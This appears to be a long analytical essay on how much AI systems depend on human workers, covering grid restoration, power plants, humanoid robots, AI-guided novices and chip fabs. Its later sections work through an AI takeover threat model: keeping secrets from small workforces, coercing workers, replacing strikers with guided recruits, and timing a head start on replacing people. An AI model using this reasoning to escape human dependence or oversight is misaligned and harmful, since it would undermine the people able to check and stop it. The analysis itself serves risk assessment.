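People brought back about 31,500 megawatts of consumption in less than a day. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain credits Red Eléctrica's simulator, on which its operators practice restarts. The training must have helped, but the link to France makes it hard to tell how much. Without outside help, Portugal took more than three and a half hours to restart its first plant.

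Software could plan the order of reconnection, and a well-prepared grid already has such a plan. The operators had difficulty carrying it out. heise online reports that some plants failed to start and that several distribution companies and large customers had trouble communicating. If a plant won't start, somebody has to go to the machine and find out why, so a restart needs plant crews even if software runs the control room.

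### Helene in the Carolinas

Hurricane Helene, which made landfall in Florida on 26 September 2024, caused damage that operators could not repair from a control room. It cut power to 2.7 million customers of the utility Duke Energy in the Carolinas, according to Charlotte Magazine's *One Year Post-Helene, A Look At Duke Energy's Response*. T&D World's *Hurricanes Helene and Milton* gives 2 million, perhaps because some counts add up repeated outages while others use the peak number of customers without power at one time.

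Repairs used 14,000 poles, more than 11,000 transformers, 31,000 crossarms and about 1,700 miles (2,700 km) of wire. S&P Global (2024) gives higher totals, including 20,000 poles, but those totals probably also cover other storms that season. Hundreds of line workers, engineers and contractors came from the Greensboro area alone, according to FOX Weather's *Linemen spent weeks away from home responding to Helene, Milton*. Across all the states Helene hit, utilities counted roughly 50,000 workers, including some from Canada. That number equals about two-fifths of America's line workers, though it also includes tree cutters, engineers and support staff.

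Duke's crews and visiting crews restored power to more than 1.1 million customers within 48 hours of landfall. On 8 October, twelve days after landfall, 84,000 customers in the North Carolina mountains still had no power (Duke Energy, 2024). Restoration therefore slowed from about 550,000 customers a day in the first two days to between 80,000 and 150,000 a day afterward, depending on which total is right. Some places needed a complete rebuild and were still waiting for it in December.

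The slowdown came partly from the order of the work. Duke repaired the backbone of its system first and then moved crews to the lines that serve individual homes and businesses, where the same effort restores fewer customers, as BIC Magazine explains. A large data center usually connects to the backbone directly, so an AI that didn't care whether anyone else had power could leave most of those local lines unrepaired.

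It could also manage with fewer workers if it had more time. If a crew of four sets three poles a day, replacing 14,000 poles takes about 18,700 person-days. That is more than 1,500 people working for twelve days, or 75 people working for a year. Most of the visiting crews were there because customers could not wait. A data center on backup generators also needs power back soon, but it needs only the few lines connecting it to a power plant.

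Those few lines may still need a lot of work. After the storm, a congressman said that 360 substations were out of service in western North Carolina. Duke replied that many had stopped because the transmission lines feeding them were damaged, S&P Global reports. Backbone lines cross mountains and forests, and crews have to reach them before starting repairs.

Duke Energy used drones and helicopters to assess the worst-hit areas. It also has "self-healing" equipment that detects a fault, isolates the damaged stretch and reroutes power around it. A year after Helene, this equipment served 2.6 million customers in the Carolinas, up from 1.2 million in 2022. It saves many customers from an outage when a tree hits a single line, but it can't reroute power if the alternative line is also down, and it can't replace broken poles.

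### What control rooms have handed to AI

Ordinary software already makes most of a control room's routine decisions. It adjusts the output of selected plants every few seconds to hold the frequency steady. In many American markets it also chooses the cheapest workable combination of plants every five minutes, and operators step in when the result looks wrong or something unexpected happens.

Language models arrived recently, mainly as assistants. NREL, an American national laboratory, described its study of language models for control-room decisions as the first of its kind. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents two NREL tools that leave the operator in charge, a model named eGridGPT and a program that helps operators interpret alarms. The alarm program is useful because a serious fault can set off hundreds of alarms within seconds.

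California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone further than most. In 2025 it began testing a program from the software company OATI that reads reports on equipment outages, which staff would otherwise search by hand. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), an announcement for a conference session, presents CAISO's work as AI's entry into grid operations, after several years in which utilities had found little use for it beyond chatbots and similar easy applications. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 engineering conference where practitioners from CAISO, OATI and two research organizations compared their experience. OATI sells such software and has reason to advertise its successes, but its account still emphasizes that one wrong recommendation could lead to an outage. None of these examples involves an AI that switches transmission lines on its own.

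### Why a person still authorizes switching

Law is part of the reason. American utilities must staff transmission desks with certified operators, and only people can be certified, so a utility could not legally leave a desk to an AI, even if the AI did well on the certification exam. But regulators could change this rule within a few years if utilities asked and the evidence was good.

Relays and self-healing equipment switch power without human approval, and neither law nor engineering rules out automatic switching in general. Utilities trust these devices because each follows a narrow rule that engineers can test in advance, and because waiting for a person would do more damage than an occasional mistake. Planned switching can usually wait for a human check, which also gives the utility, its insurers and the courts someone to hold responsible.

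Control room operators don't always know the state of the grid. During the Iberian blackout, distribution companies had no live view of solar installations below one megawatt, many of which disconnected. A switch may also show as open when one of its contacts has stuck closed. If a crew is working on the line behind it, closing the wrong breaker could kill someone. Crews therefore check with their own instruments that a line is dead, ground it, and tag the switches that nobody may close until the crew releases them.

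This safeguard depends on people at both ends, and less of it would be needed as machines took over the repairs. Losing a robot on a live line would still be expensive, but its owner could accept a risk that utilities are not allowed to take with workers. Better sensors would also help. The lasting technical obstacle is poor information about equipment, which limits human operators as much as it would limit an AI.

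### Nuclear, gas, hydro and solar

Power sources differ greatly in how many people they need on site. The staff per gigawatt delivered is the staff per gigawatt of capacity divided by the plant's average output as a share of its capacity. The inputs below are for American plants and are rough assumptions, except for the nuclear staffing figure, which is reasonably firm.

| Source | Staff per GW of capacity | Share of full output | Staff per GW delivered | If the crew stays away |
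|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 500–800 | 90% | 560–890 | Fuel lasts up to two years, but one fault can shut down the whole reactor |
| Gas | 25–50 | 60% | 40–80 | Runs only while the pipeline delivers, and filters clog |
| Hydro | 50–150 | 40% | 130–380 | Water keeps arriving, but debris blocks the intakes |
| Solar with batteries | 20–100 | 25% | 80–400 | Output declines gradually as dirt builds up and inverters fail |

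Gas looks best only because the table leaves out the people who drill the wells and run the pipeline's compressors. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has a large permanent crew and needs few deliveries. It refuels every 18 to 24 months, when around a thousand extra workers typically arrive for about a month.

Hydroelectric and solar plants tolerate neglect better. Utilities already run many small hydro stations by remote control and send a crew when something needs attention. A solar farm has many separate inverters, which convert the panels' direct current for the grid. If five of the 250 inverters on a one-gigawatt farm fail, the farm loses 2% of its output. At a nuclear plant, one failed pump can stop all output until someone repairs it.

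Solar power needs most of its labor during construction. Dwarkesh Podcast gives a figure of 30,000 people to build the power supply for one data center, far more than any of these plants needs to operate. An AI that could arrange the construction while people were still willing to do it would then depend on only a small crew for years, though the batteries would eventually wear out.

### A data center with its own power plant

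A data center that generates its own electricity no longer needs the regional control room or the crews who repair distant lines, and a storm two states away can't cut off its power. But the owner has to provide for that one site what the grid otherwise would, starting with spare capacity.

Suppose an off-grid site needs ten gas turbines running, and each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the owner installs exactly ten, all of them will be running at once only about 60% of the time. With 12 turbines, the site is short of power for about 170 hours a year, and with 14, for less than four. To get that last level of reliability, the owner has to buy and maintain 40% more turbines than the site needs at any one time. A large grid can be as reliable with proportionally far less spare capacity, because when one plant is out, any of hundreds of others can replace its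 output.

Balancing supply and demand also gets harder, because a fault in a large training run may stop all its GPUs at once. This is a small disturbance on a big grid, but on an isolated 60-hertz system with an inertia of 4 seconds, losing load equal to half the generating capacity would raise the frequency by 3.75 hertz per second, and the turbines would trip almost immediately. Batteries with fast controls can absorb the change, but engineers have to design the battery system, set its relays and test it against the servers' actual behavior.

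The owner also needs plant operators, turbine mechanics and people to maintain the switchgear. Staffing five posts around the clock takes 21 people, not counting the mechanics, which is a tiny fraction of a regional grid's workforce. A gas plant, however, replaces the long transmission line with a long pipeline that outside workers have to maintain. Only a site with its own solar panels or hydropower needs neither a pipeline nor a transmission line.

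On-site generation thus reduces the number of people an AI depends on much more than the range of skills it needs. An AI might be able to coerce a few dozen workers, but they would be hard to replace if they walked out, since no neighboring crew would know the plant. Many owners will probably also want a grid connection, and they would then need both plant and grid workers.

### The control room or the bucket truck

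Field repair looks harder to automate than control-room work. Control-room operators already receive their information as data and act by sending messages and switching commands, so an AI could take over one decision at a time while the operator watched. A line crew has to reach the fault over storm-damaged roads, judge which leaning tree will fall next, and handle heavy equipment high above the ground. Some Chinese utilities use robots on bucket trucks to attach wires to live lines, but a crew brings the robot and sets it up.

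American job projections point the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of plant operators, distributors and dispatchers to fall by 4% between 2025 and 2035, and the number of line workers to grow by 7% between 2024 and 2034. This is only mild support, because such projections also reflect how much grid the country plans to build and have a poor record of anticipating new technology.

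The strongest reason to think control room work is harder to automate is that serious emergencies are rare. An operator may work for decades without a total blackout, so an AI could do well every day for a year and still fail when one happened. Simulators can test the AI on such emergencies. If it restored the grid in 300 varied simulated blackouts without a failure, we could be about 95% confident that its failure rate in such simulations was below 1% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). The simulations would have to include plants that refuse to start, relays with the wrong settings and distribution companies that don't answer. After that, the AI would have to run the grid in a real region for at least a year, including a storm season, while certified operators supervised it and recorded every time they had to step in.

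The test for field repair is easier to judge and further from being passed. After an ordinary storm, a utility would send only machines to a line with broken poles and fallen trees. With nobody on site or controlling them remotely, the machines would have to find the damage, make the line safe, rebuild it and put it back into service. An inspector could check the work afterward, and the next storm would test it. The trials could reasonably start on a flat road beside a field, but the machines would also have to work on a washed-out track in the mountains, where Duke's crews were still working weeks after Helene.

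## Replacing skilled workers with robots or with novices guided by AI

An AI that lost its line crews or fab technicians could try to replace them with general-purpose robots, or with novices following its instructions. Machines built for one setting, such as Lam's Dextro, perform only the tasks their designers planned for. A substitute for a whole worker also has to handle the odd jobs between those tasks, many of which nobody has listed.

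To replace a skilled worker, a robot would need to see what is in front of it, work out what to do, and have hands that can do it and a body that runs for a long time between repairs. Novices guided by AI already have the hands and the body, so their success depends on how much skill the AI can pass on by talking.

### What the humanoids of 2026 do all day

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, which suits them to fabs, substations and crawl spaces designed for people. Shipments are growing fast. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, cites an estimate of roughly 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The total for 2026 had passed 38,000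 by the end of September, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

Few of these robots do the kind of work that AI depends on. Counterpoint Research estimates that in the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. But TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 robots shipped, with more than 70% in industrial and commercial use. Different categories may explain part of the gap, since a company that rents out robots for entertainment is arguably a commercial user. Either way, shipment statistics are a poor guide to how many humanoids do useful work.

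Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. One Chinese theme-park group expected to have about 1,000 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, by the end of the year. AgiBot's robots also load machines and assemble parts in electronics and car-parts factories, but a Counterpoint analyst told IT Home that manufacturing and warehouse projects in general were still proofs of concept.

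Price is no longer the main obstacle to using humanoid robots. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million), according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 a robot, or less if some of the revenue came from other products, and an American technician earns more than that in a year. It is still unclear whether a robot does enough work to repay its price. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) lists proof of a return on investment among the tests the industry still faces.

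The supply of humanoid robots may stop being a limit fairly soon. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, after growth of nearly 95% a year. That growth rate implies shipments of about 18,000 in 2025 and 35,000 in 2026, and a total of roughly a million from 2026 to 2030. Actual shipments passed the 2026 figure within nine months. A million robots would slightly outnumber the 951,000 people in the higher estimate of AI's direct workforce, and each robot could work more than one shift.

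### Better brains in today's bodies

In her conversation with Lee, Cotra argues that brains limit humanoids more than bodies do, and cites self-driving cars, where she thinks the same was true. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, takes a similar view. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined a superintelligent AI in a data center steering the arms of a prototype such as Tesla's Optimus. He expected the AI to learn to weld and drive screws very quickly, and thought that making enough robots would take longer. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, likewise expects robots to multiply once AI can do human cognitive work.

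If they are right, AI's dependence on people could shrink suddenly. A software update might turn the tens of thousands of humanoids in theme parks, shops and laboratories into technicians. If Lee is right that the robots' bodies are inadequate, they would remain useless for maintenance, and manufacturers would have to start again with a better design.

Remote control can distinguish the two possibilities. If a skilled technician can do a job by steering a robot from a distance, the robot's body is good enough and it lacks only the intelligence to do the job on its own. The evidence so far favors Lee. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on sessions in which people steer robots to record training examples. Holson says the operators feel no force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers beyond opening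 and closing them. He guesses from videos that the robots are precise to within one to three centimeters. That is enough for folding towels, but probably not for handling an optical transceiver, which is only about two centimeters wide.

But the clumsy link between operator and robot may account for much of this. An AI could read the robot's sensors and drive its motors directly, so it might do more with the same robot than a person with a headset can.

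The AI also has to be right nearly every time. TrendForce reports that a Xiaomi robot succeeded at 98% of screw-fastening tasks in a car factory. If that is the rate per screw and errors are independent, the robot would finish a 20-screw job without a mistake about two times in three. On a car line, someone nearby can fix the mistakes. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software of Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, handled 99% of cases correctly, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

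### Seventeen thousand touch receptors

Brooks thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data to teach robots to use their hands. Tesla and its competitor Figure rely on video of people at work, hoping to repeat the success of AI systems that learned speech, images and text from huge collections of examples. Brooks argues that engineers already knew how to capture those signals and which parts of them mattered. Telephone engineers, for instance, knew how far they could compress speech before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A video of someone seating a vacuum seal therefore lacks much of the touch information that guided the person's fingers.

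The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks illustrates what they contribute with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anesthetized, and she fumbles repeatedly, drops a match she can't pick up again, and needs four times as long.

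Robot hands have a durability problem as well. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. He concludes that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the problem is only a few years from being solved. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

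Clara Collier mentioned a common reply to Brooks when she interviewed Cotra and Lee. A self-driving car's cameras can't do everything the human eye does, but lidar and radar make up for it. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Some tools already replace touch with measurement. A torque wrench measures how tight a bolt is more accurately than a hand can, and a helium detector finds leaks nobody could feel.

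Manufacturers are also adding touch sensors. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand from the company Sharpa with more than 1,000 sensors in each fingertip, about as many as a human fingertip has, though Sharpa is cautious about general-purpose dexterity. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink says it has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, and its newest model senses touch over its entire surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). But many sensors alone don't make a hand skilled. A researcher who develops artificial skin writes in the University of Oxford's *The science of human touch* that robots can sort thousands of parcels an hour but show their limits as soon as they have to touch something gently.

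The match experiment is more encouraging for robots than Brooks suggests. The woman's fingertips were numb, but with good eyesight and a capable brain she still lit the match in 28 seconds. A manufacturer couldn't accept workers at a quarter of normal speed, but an AI that only needed to keep its hardware running could let a two-hour repair take eight. Poor touch is a more serious problem when it causes damage. If a robot pinches a seal without noticing, the leak test will reveal the mistake and the robot can try again, but a cracked mirror might take months to replace.

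### Batteries and breakdowns

Lee considers reliability and repair at least as large an obstacle as robots' hands. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also gives the real example of Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along sidewalks. Six years before the conversation, Lee saw them working well at an American university and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown much larger since, but the robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that making them reliable took more engineering than expected, and that maintenance used up thin profits.

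Short battery life is the smaller problem because an owner can buy more robots or spare batteries. Two robots that take turns working for two hours and charging for two can fill a round-the-clock post that would otherwise take 4.2 people. Only jobs without a convenient pause, such as a repair high on a remote pylon, need longer battery life.

Breakdowns matter more because they bring people back into the count. If people do the repairs, the number of mechanics is

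M = (N × b × h) / 2,000

where N is the number of robots, b is how often each breaks down in a year, h is the hours of work per repair, and 2,000 is the hours a mechanic works in a year. For a million robots that each take ten hours to repair, the results are:

| Each robot breaks down | Mechanics needed |
|---|---|
| Once a week | 260,000 |
| Once a month | 60,000 |
| Once a year | 5,000 |

How often robots break down could determine whether an AI with a million of them needed hundreds of thousands of mechanics or a few thousand. The time between failures would be a much better number to track than shipments, but Counterpoint Research's report gives no figures for it or for battery life.

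Robots could also repair one another. If a robot works for 140 hours between breakdowns and another robot needs 30 hours to fix it, repairs would take about a fifth as much time as useful work. That is a lot of time, but bearable as long as spare motors and gears keep arriving. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke every week. But the robots doing the repairs would need hands good enough to rebuild a hand, so this still depends on solving the problem of dexterity.

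Lee and Kokotajlo both compare robots with aircraft. Lee points out that airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch as a bird does, and a finger that heals may be just as hard to copy. Kokotajlo notes that people have built planes for a century even though planes can't heal themselves. But planes have always needed mechanics, so the comparison supports Lee on whether people remain necessary.

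### One person and ten fixed arms

Lee expects most factories to automate without humanoids. He says a simpler, sturdier robot can already do 90% of the work in most tasks if a person sets a box of parts beside it. In a hypothetical factory, a fixed arm costs $2 an hour to own and run, and a worker who costs $30 an hour keeps ten arms supplied. Each arm and its share of the worker's time then cost $5 an hour. A humanoid that replaced both would have to cost less than that while working as fast and breaking down as rarely as the arm.

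This is a good reason to think humanoids won't replace fixed arms, but a weaker reason to think they won't replace the worker, because a humanoid that kept all ten arms supplied would compete with a $30 wage. Counterpoint Research also sees practical humanoid systems emerging for jobs including carrying and sorting. The person would keep the rarer tasks, such as finding out why an arm has stopped.

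As the arms improve, owners have less reason to automate the work that people still do. If one person can look after 100 arms, replacing that person saves 30 cents per arm each hour, but a robot that misjudged a fault could stop all 100. Businesses might therefore keep a few people in every plant long after machines could replace them. An AI that wanted to be independent of people might pay to replace them anyway.

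Cotra expects specialized machines to account for much of the reduction in human labor, so her argument doesn't depend on humanoids, though she thinks general-purpose robots will be necessary for unusual tasks. Lee treats humanoids as the main warning sign, and says a rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't especially good. The growth in 2026 looks like the beginning of such a rise. But he was thinking of cheap, reliable machines that get a lot of work done, and robots that greet visitors are weak evidence of that.

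### An expert voice in a novice's ear

The people who remain need little skill if an AI can see what they see through a camera and talk them through each step over an earpiece. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a superintelligent AI could coach people who knew nothing about construction through their phones, even telling them when a part needs to go in the other way around. He calls such a worker a "moist robot". In his account, a company with such an AI would begin by paying millions of people to build and staff its factories.

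*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, describes a rapid industrial expansion that starts with AI-directed human labor and moves on to factories full of autonomous robots. Human labor comes first because directing people requires only better thinking, while replacing them also requires better machines. The AI would use the workers' cameras and microphones to advise each of them, and would study the recordings to improve whole factories.

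Davidson and Hadshar estimate that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Better-directed workers would contribute a factor of two, better-run organizations a factor of three, and office workers who moved to manual jobs another factor of two. They round the product, 12, down to ten because each factor is rough. According to one of their readers, David Manheim thinks they underestimate how far the very best workers surpass the average, which would make the estimate too low. But the first two factors overlap, since firms can be more productive partly because they have better workers, so multiplying them may overstate the gain. In a fab, the speed of the process tools also limits output. A perfectly directed technician could shorten stoppages but couldn't make an etcher etch ten times as fast.

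By the same estimate, if AI direction made workers six times as productive, a workforce of 951,000 could shrink to about 160,000 with no loss of output. The real reduction would be smaller because each site would still need a minimum crew.

Guidance should work best where the novice gets a quick and clear sign that a step has succeeded, because the AI can then correct mistakes as they happen. By this standard, the jobs in the chain differ widely:

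| Job | Sign that it worked | When the sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Reseating an optical transceiver | The link comes back | Within seconds |
| Tightening a joint in a power cable | The torque wrench reading, then a thermal image under load | At once for the reading, perhaps months for the image |
| Resealing a vacuum chamber | The leak test | After an hour or so |
| Cleaning an etch chamber | Particle counts on test wafers | After hours or days |
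| Growing a silicon crystal | Measurements of the finished ingot | After the whole run |

Spoken guidance can also come too late to prevent an injury. A warning takes about a second to say, which is too long if someone's hand is already moving toward a live copper bar. An AI that cared about its workers, or about the equipment, would have them lock the power off and test everything before starting, as electricians do. It would then depend on novices following these tedious steps every time. ASML guided repairs through headsets in 2020, but the people wearing them were already trained, so those repairs don't show how well novices would do.

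### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested part of the idea. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five laboratory tasks in four-hour sessions. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of the time. Staff told participants what result to produce but not how, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment.

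Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show which group did better. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%, so the tasks were much harder than they had expected.

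The partial results slightly favor the language models. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74, which would mean a moderate harm, to 2.62. The group with the models also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Growing cells was the task closest to a skilled trade. It requires sterile technique and an eye for whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Of the novices with language models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Surprisingly, more than half of the beginners with neither a teacher nor an AI learned a delicate manual skill in eight weeks, which suggests that unwritten knowledge is sometimes less of a barrier than people in a trade believe. Assembling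 DNA went badly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix that even if the novices' manual skills didn't improve.

Participants also used the models very differently from how Kokotajlo imagines. They had to notice a problem, decide to ask about it and describe it. Of those with access to the models, 40% never uploaded a picture. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how a movement should look. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access came to see the models as less helpful, while those without access grew more convinced that they were missing something.

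Guidance might help more with wiring or tool repair than it did in this trial. AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and an AI that watched continuously could point out a mistake the novice hadn't noticed. The comparison group also had access to many public videos about laboratory work. A technician is much less likely to find a video about overhauling an EUV light source, so an AI with the maker's 90,000 work instructions would add more.

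Other differences made the trial easier than these jobs. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. A failed cell culture injured no one, whereas a novice who closes the wrong breaker could injure or kill someone. Repairs also begin with a diagnosis, while the participants already knew what they had to produce. A more direct test would compare novices wearing headsets with qualified technicians as both groups replaced the same pumps and cleaned the same chambers. Researchers would need to follow the equipment for several months afterward, because bad work in these jobs often shows up late.

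### If every chip worker vanished

An AI can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have. This problem underlies Lee's guess that the fabs might take decades to restart if their whole workforce vanished.

Decades seems too long an estimate for humanity. Retired chip workers would still be around, and the EUV project in Shenzhen shows how much a determined state can achieve with a group of veterans. The people restarting the fabs would also have finished EUV scanners to study, whereas ASML had to invent them. An AI would be worse off if everyone had died, because it would have no veterans to ask. It would have to rely on what it had already learned or on experiments, the two options Cotra suggests to Lee.

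Her first reply, training on the specialists' work beforehand, is most convincing for common problems. If an AI company records everything that happens in a fab for a year, it will capture a weekly fault about 50 times but have only about a 10% chance of capturing one that occurs once in ten years. With recordings from 20 similar fabs, that chance rises to 86%, although one example may not be enough to learn from. Tool makers see the same machines at many customers, so they are in a better position to train such a system than any single chipmaker. But chipmakers guard their process data, and recordings don't capture what a technician feels by hand during a repair.

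Learning by trial and error, Cotra's second reply, is limited by how fast a fab can produce chips. Intelligence can reduce the number of trials, but it can't make wafers move through a fab much faster. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturing a logic chip takes 12 weeks. If some faults show up only in finished chips and an AI needs 20 full rounds to find and correct them, restarting production takes more than four and a half years. If the AI learns enough from each round to need only five, restarting takes a little over a year. Trying many variations in each round and testing single steps within days could help the AI reduce the number of rounds.

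These numbers are guesses, but they suggest years rather than decades, provided that the tools keep working. That is a lot to assume, because the AI would be practicing on machines it didn't yet know how to maintain, and each failed experiment would use up parts and chemicals it might not be able to replace. Lee's pessimism therefore looks more justified if the suppliers disappear along with the fab workers.

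The two replies also differ in how much warning people would get. Training an AI on specialists' work requires cameras, contracts and access to fabs, so outsiders could see it happening. An AI's ability to learn an unfamiliar factory by trial and error would be invisible until someone tested it. A chipmaker could run such a test by giving an idle production line for older chips to an AI and a crew with no chip experience. They would have the manuals but no contact with the former staff, and the chipmaker would measure how long they took to reach the line's previous yield.

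### When a few thousand people are enough

A small workforce offers less protection against a takeover, as Cotra warns, partly because it costs less to pay. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, which a large company could afford. Paying 5 million people the same would cost $5 trillion, more than almost any country produces in a year.

Secrecy also becomes easier with fewer people. If each of N workers independently has a probability p of reporting what is going on, the chance that nobody reports it is

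(1 − p)ᴺ

If each worker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the secret, a workforce of 100 would keep it about 90% of the time, and a workforce of 1,000 about 37% of the time. With 10,000 workers, the chance of keeping it is about one in 22,000. Real workers talk to one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and the authorities might ignore a single report, but the chance of keeping a secret still falls steeply as the group grows.

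In an earlier discussion with readers of Understanding AI, Lee used a similar point to argue that a hostile AI couldn't simply hire people to build an army of killer robots. It would need permits for the factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would also need many workers with the right skills, some of whom would work out what they were building and tell the government. One reader replied that staff in an Amazon warehouse follow a computer's instructions on what to pick and pack, and wouldn't know if a hostile AI had taken over.

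AI-guided workers would be in much the same position as the warehouse staff. An experienced engineer who installs a machine usually understands what it is for, but a novice who hears only the next instruction may never learn enough about the job to become suspicious. A small group is also easier to coerce, because guards or surveillance systems can watch a few thousand people at a handful of sites far more closely than millions spread across an economy.

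A smaller workforce gives each remaining member more power, as long as nobody else can do the job. If an AI relied on 2,000 specialists, a few dozen who refused to work might stop the chip supply. Robots would reduce the number of people an AI needed, but those who remained could still be specialists who are hard to replace. Guidance from an AI would weaken even their position, because if the AI could teach the job to anyone with an earpiece, it could replace 2,000 strikers with new recruits.

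## How long the hardware lasts without people, and when machines could take over

Workers who are hard to replace have power over an AI only if its hardware fails before their replacements are ready. Two lengths of time therefore matter for every job. Endurance (E) is how long the hardware keeps working after people stop doing the job. Replacement time (R) is how long it takes until machines, or newly trained people, can do it well enough. R measures how long the dependence lasts, and E measures how soon the loss does damage. If R is longer than E, the AI has to go without for

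G = R − E

If R is shorter than E, the replacements arrive before the hardware has failed.

### Grid control and lithography service

The human job whose loss would disrupt an AI first may not be the one that takes longest to replace. The figures below are illustrative, though the six-year GPU lifetime is the midpoint of the five-to-seven-year range given by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI.

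| Job | E | R | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control | 1 hour | 2 years | 2 years, starting almost at once |
| Lithography service, for an AI that only wants to keep running | 6 years | 15 years | 9 years, starting after year 6 |
| Lithography service, for an AI that wants to grow | 6 months | 15 years | 14.5 years, starting after month 6 |

The two lithography rows differ because losing ASML's engineers would end growth long before it stopped the chips already in data centers.

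An AI that expected to lose its workers could start replacing them while they were still there. To lose everyone without an interruption, it would need a head start of

H = max(Rᵢ − Eᵢ)

which is the largest gap among all the jobs it can't do without. For the AI that only wants to keep running, H is nine years. Lithography sets that figure, although the grid would fail first. Stockpiling chips shortens the wait. If a reserve raised the endurance for lithography to 12 years, a head start of three years would be enough.

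Without a head start, the AI couldn't close the gaps in parallel. Robots can't practice on scanners during a blackout, so two years without power would also delay lithography, and the AI might not be running to organize either job. It would first have to secure the jobs that can go undone for the least time, however easy they were.

Endurance also depends on how much of its hardware the AI can afford to lose. If chips fail at a constant rate λ and the AI needs only a fraction f of them, it has

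E = ln(1/f) / λ

If 2% of chips are lost each month, the lower of the rates for IBM's clusters, an AI that needs only a hundredth of its chips could run for 19 years, and one that needs half could run for just under three. Aging would shorten the longer period, but the AI could switch most of its chips off and keep them as spares.

### If everyone vanished tonight

Automatic controls would hold the grid's frequency steady for a while. But factories without workers would use less electricity, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, as they did in Spain before the blackout of 2025. Nobody would be there to connect the reactors that lower the voltage, restart a plant that had tripped or deliver fuel. One participant in an online forum discussion about AI takeover expected grids to collapse within days and power to run out within two weeks. These figures are guesses based on two Reddit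 comments, and a region with plenty of hydropower might last longer.

Many fab lines would stop even sooner. On 23 April 2026, Samsung workers rallied for higher pay, and many skipped the night shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The union says production during that shift fell by 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, and by 18% in memory (Reuters, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*, 2026). TrendForce cites Korean reports that these figures measure how many wafers moved between tools, and that the number fell by 74.3% on one line.

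The loss of finished chips was probably smaller, because a wafer that waits until morning is usually just delayed. The union also had an interest in large numbers. Even so, the night shows that a fab can lose much of its output within hours when many, but presumably not all, of its workers stay away. Memory output fell less, which fits the view that memory lines are more automated.

Fortune (2026) reports that Samsung thought the 18-day strike planned for May could cause a full shutdown. Samsung had reason to stress the danger because it was trying to limit the strike. All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* estimates that, assuming everyone comes back, production could take another two to three weeks to return to normal after such a stoppage because automated lines need time to restart and settle.

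| Time after people vanish | What probably stops | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Many fab lines | Nobody clears stoppages |
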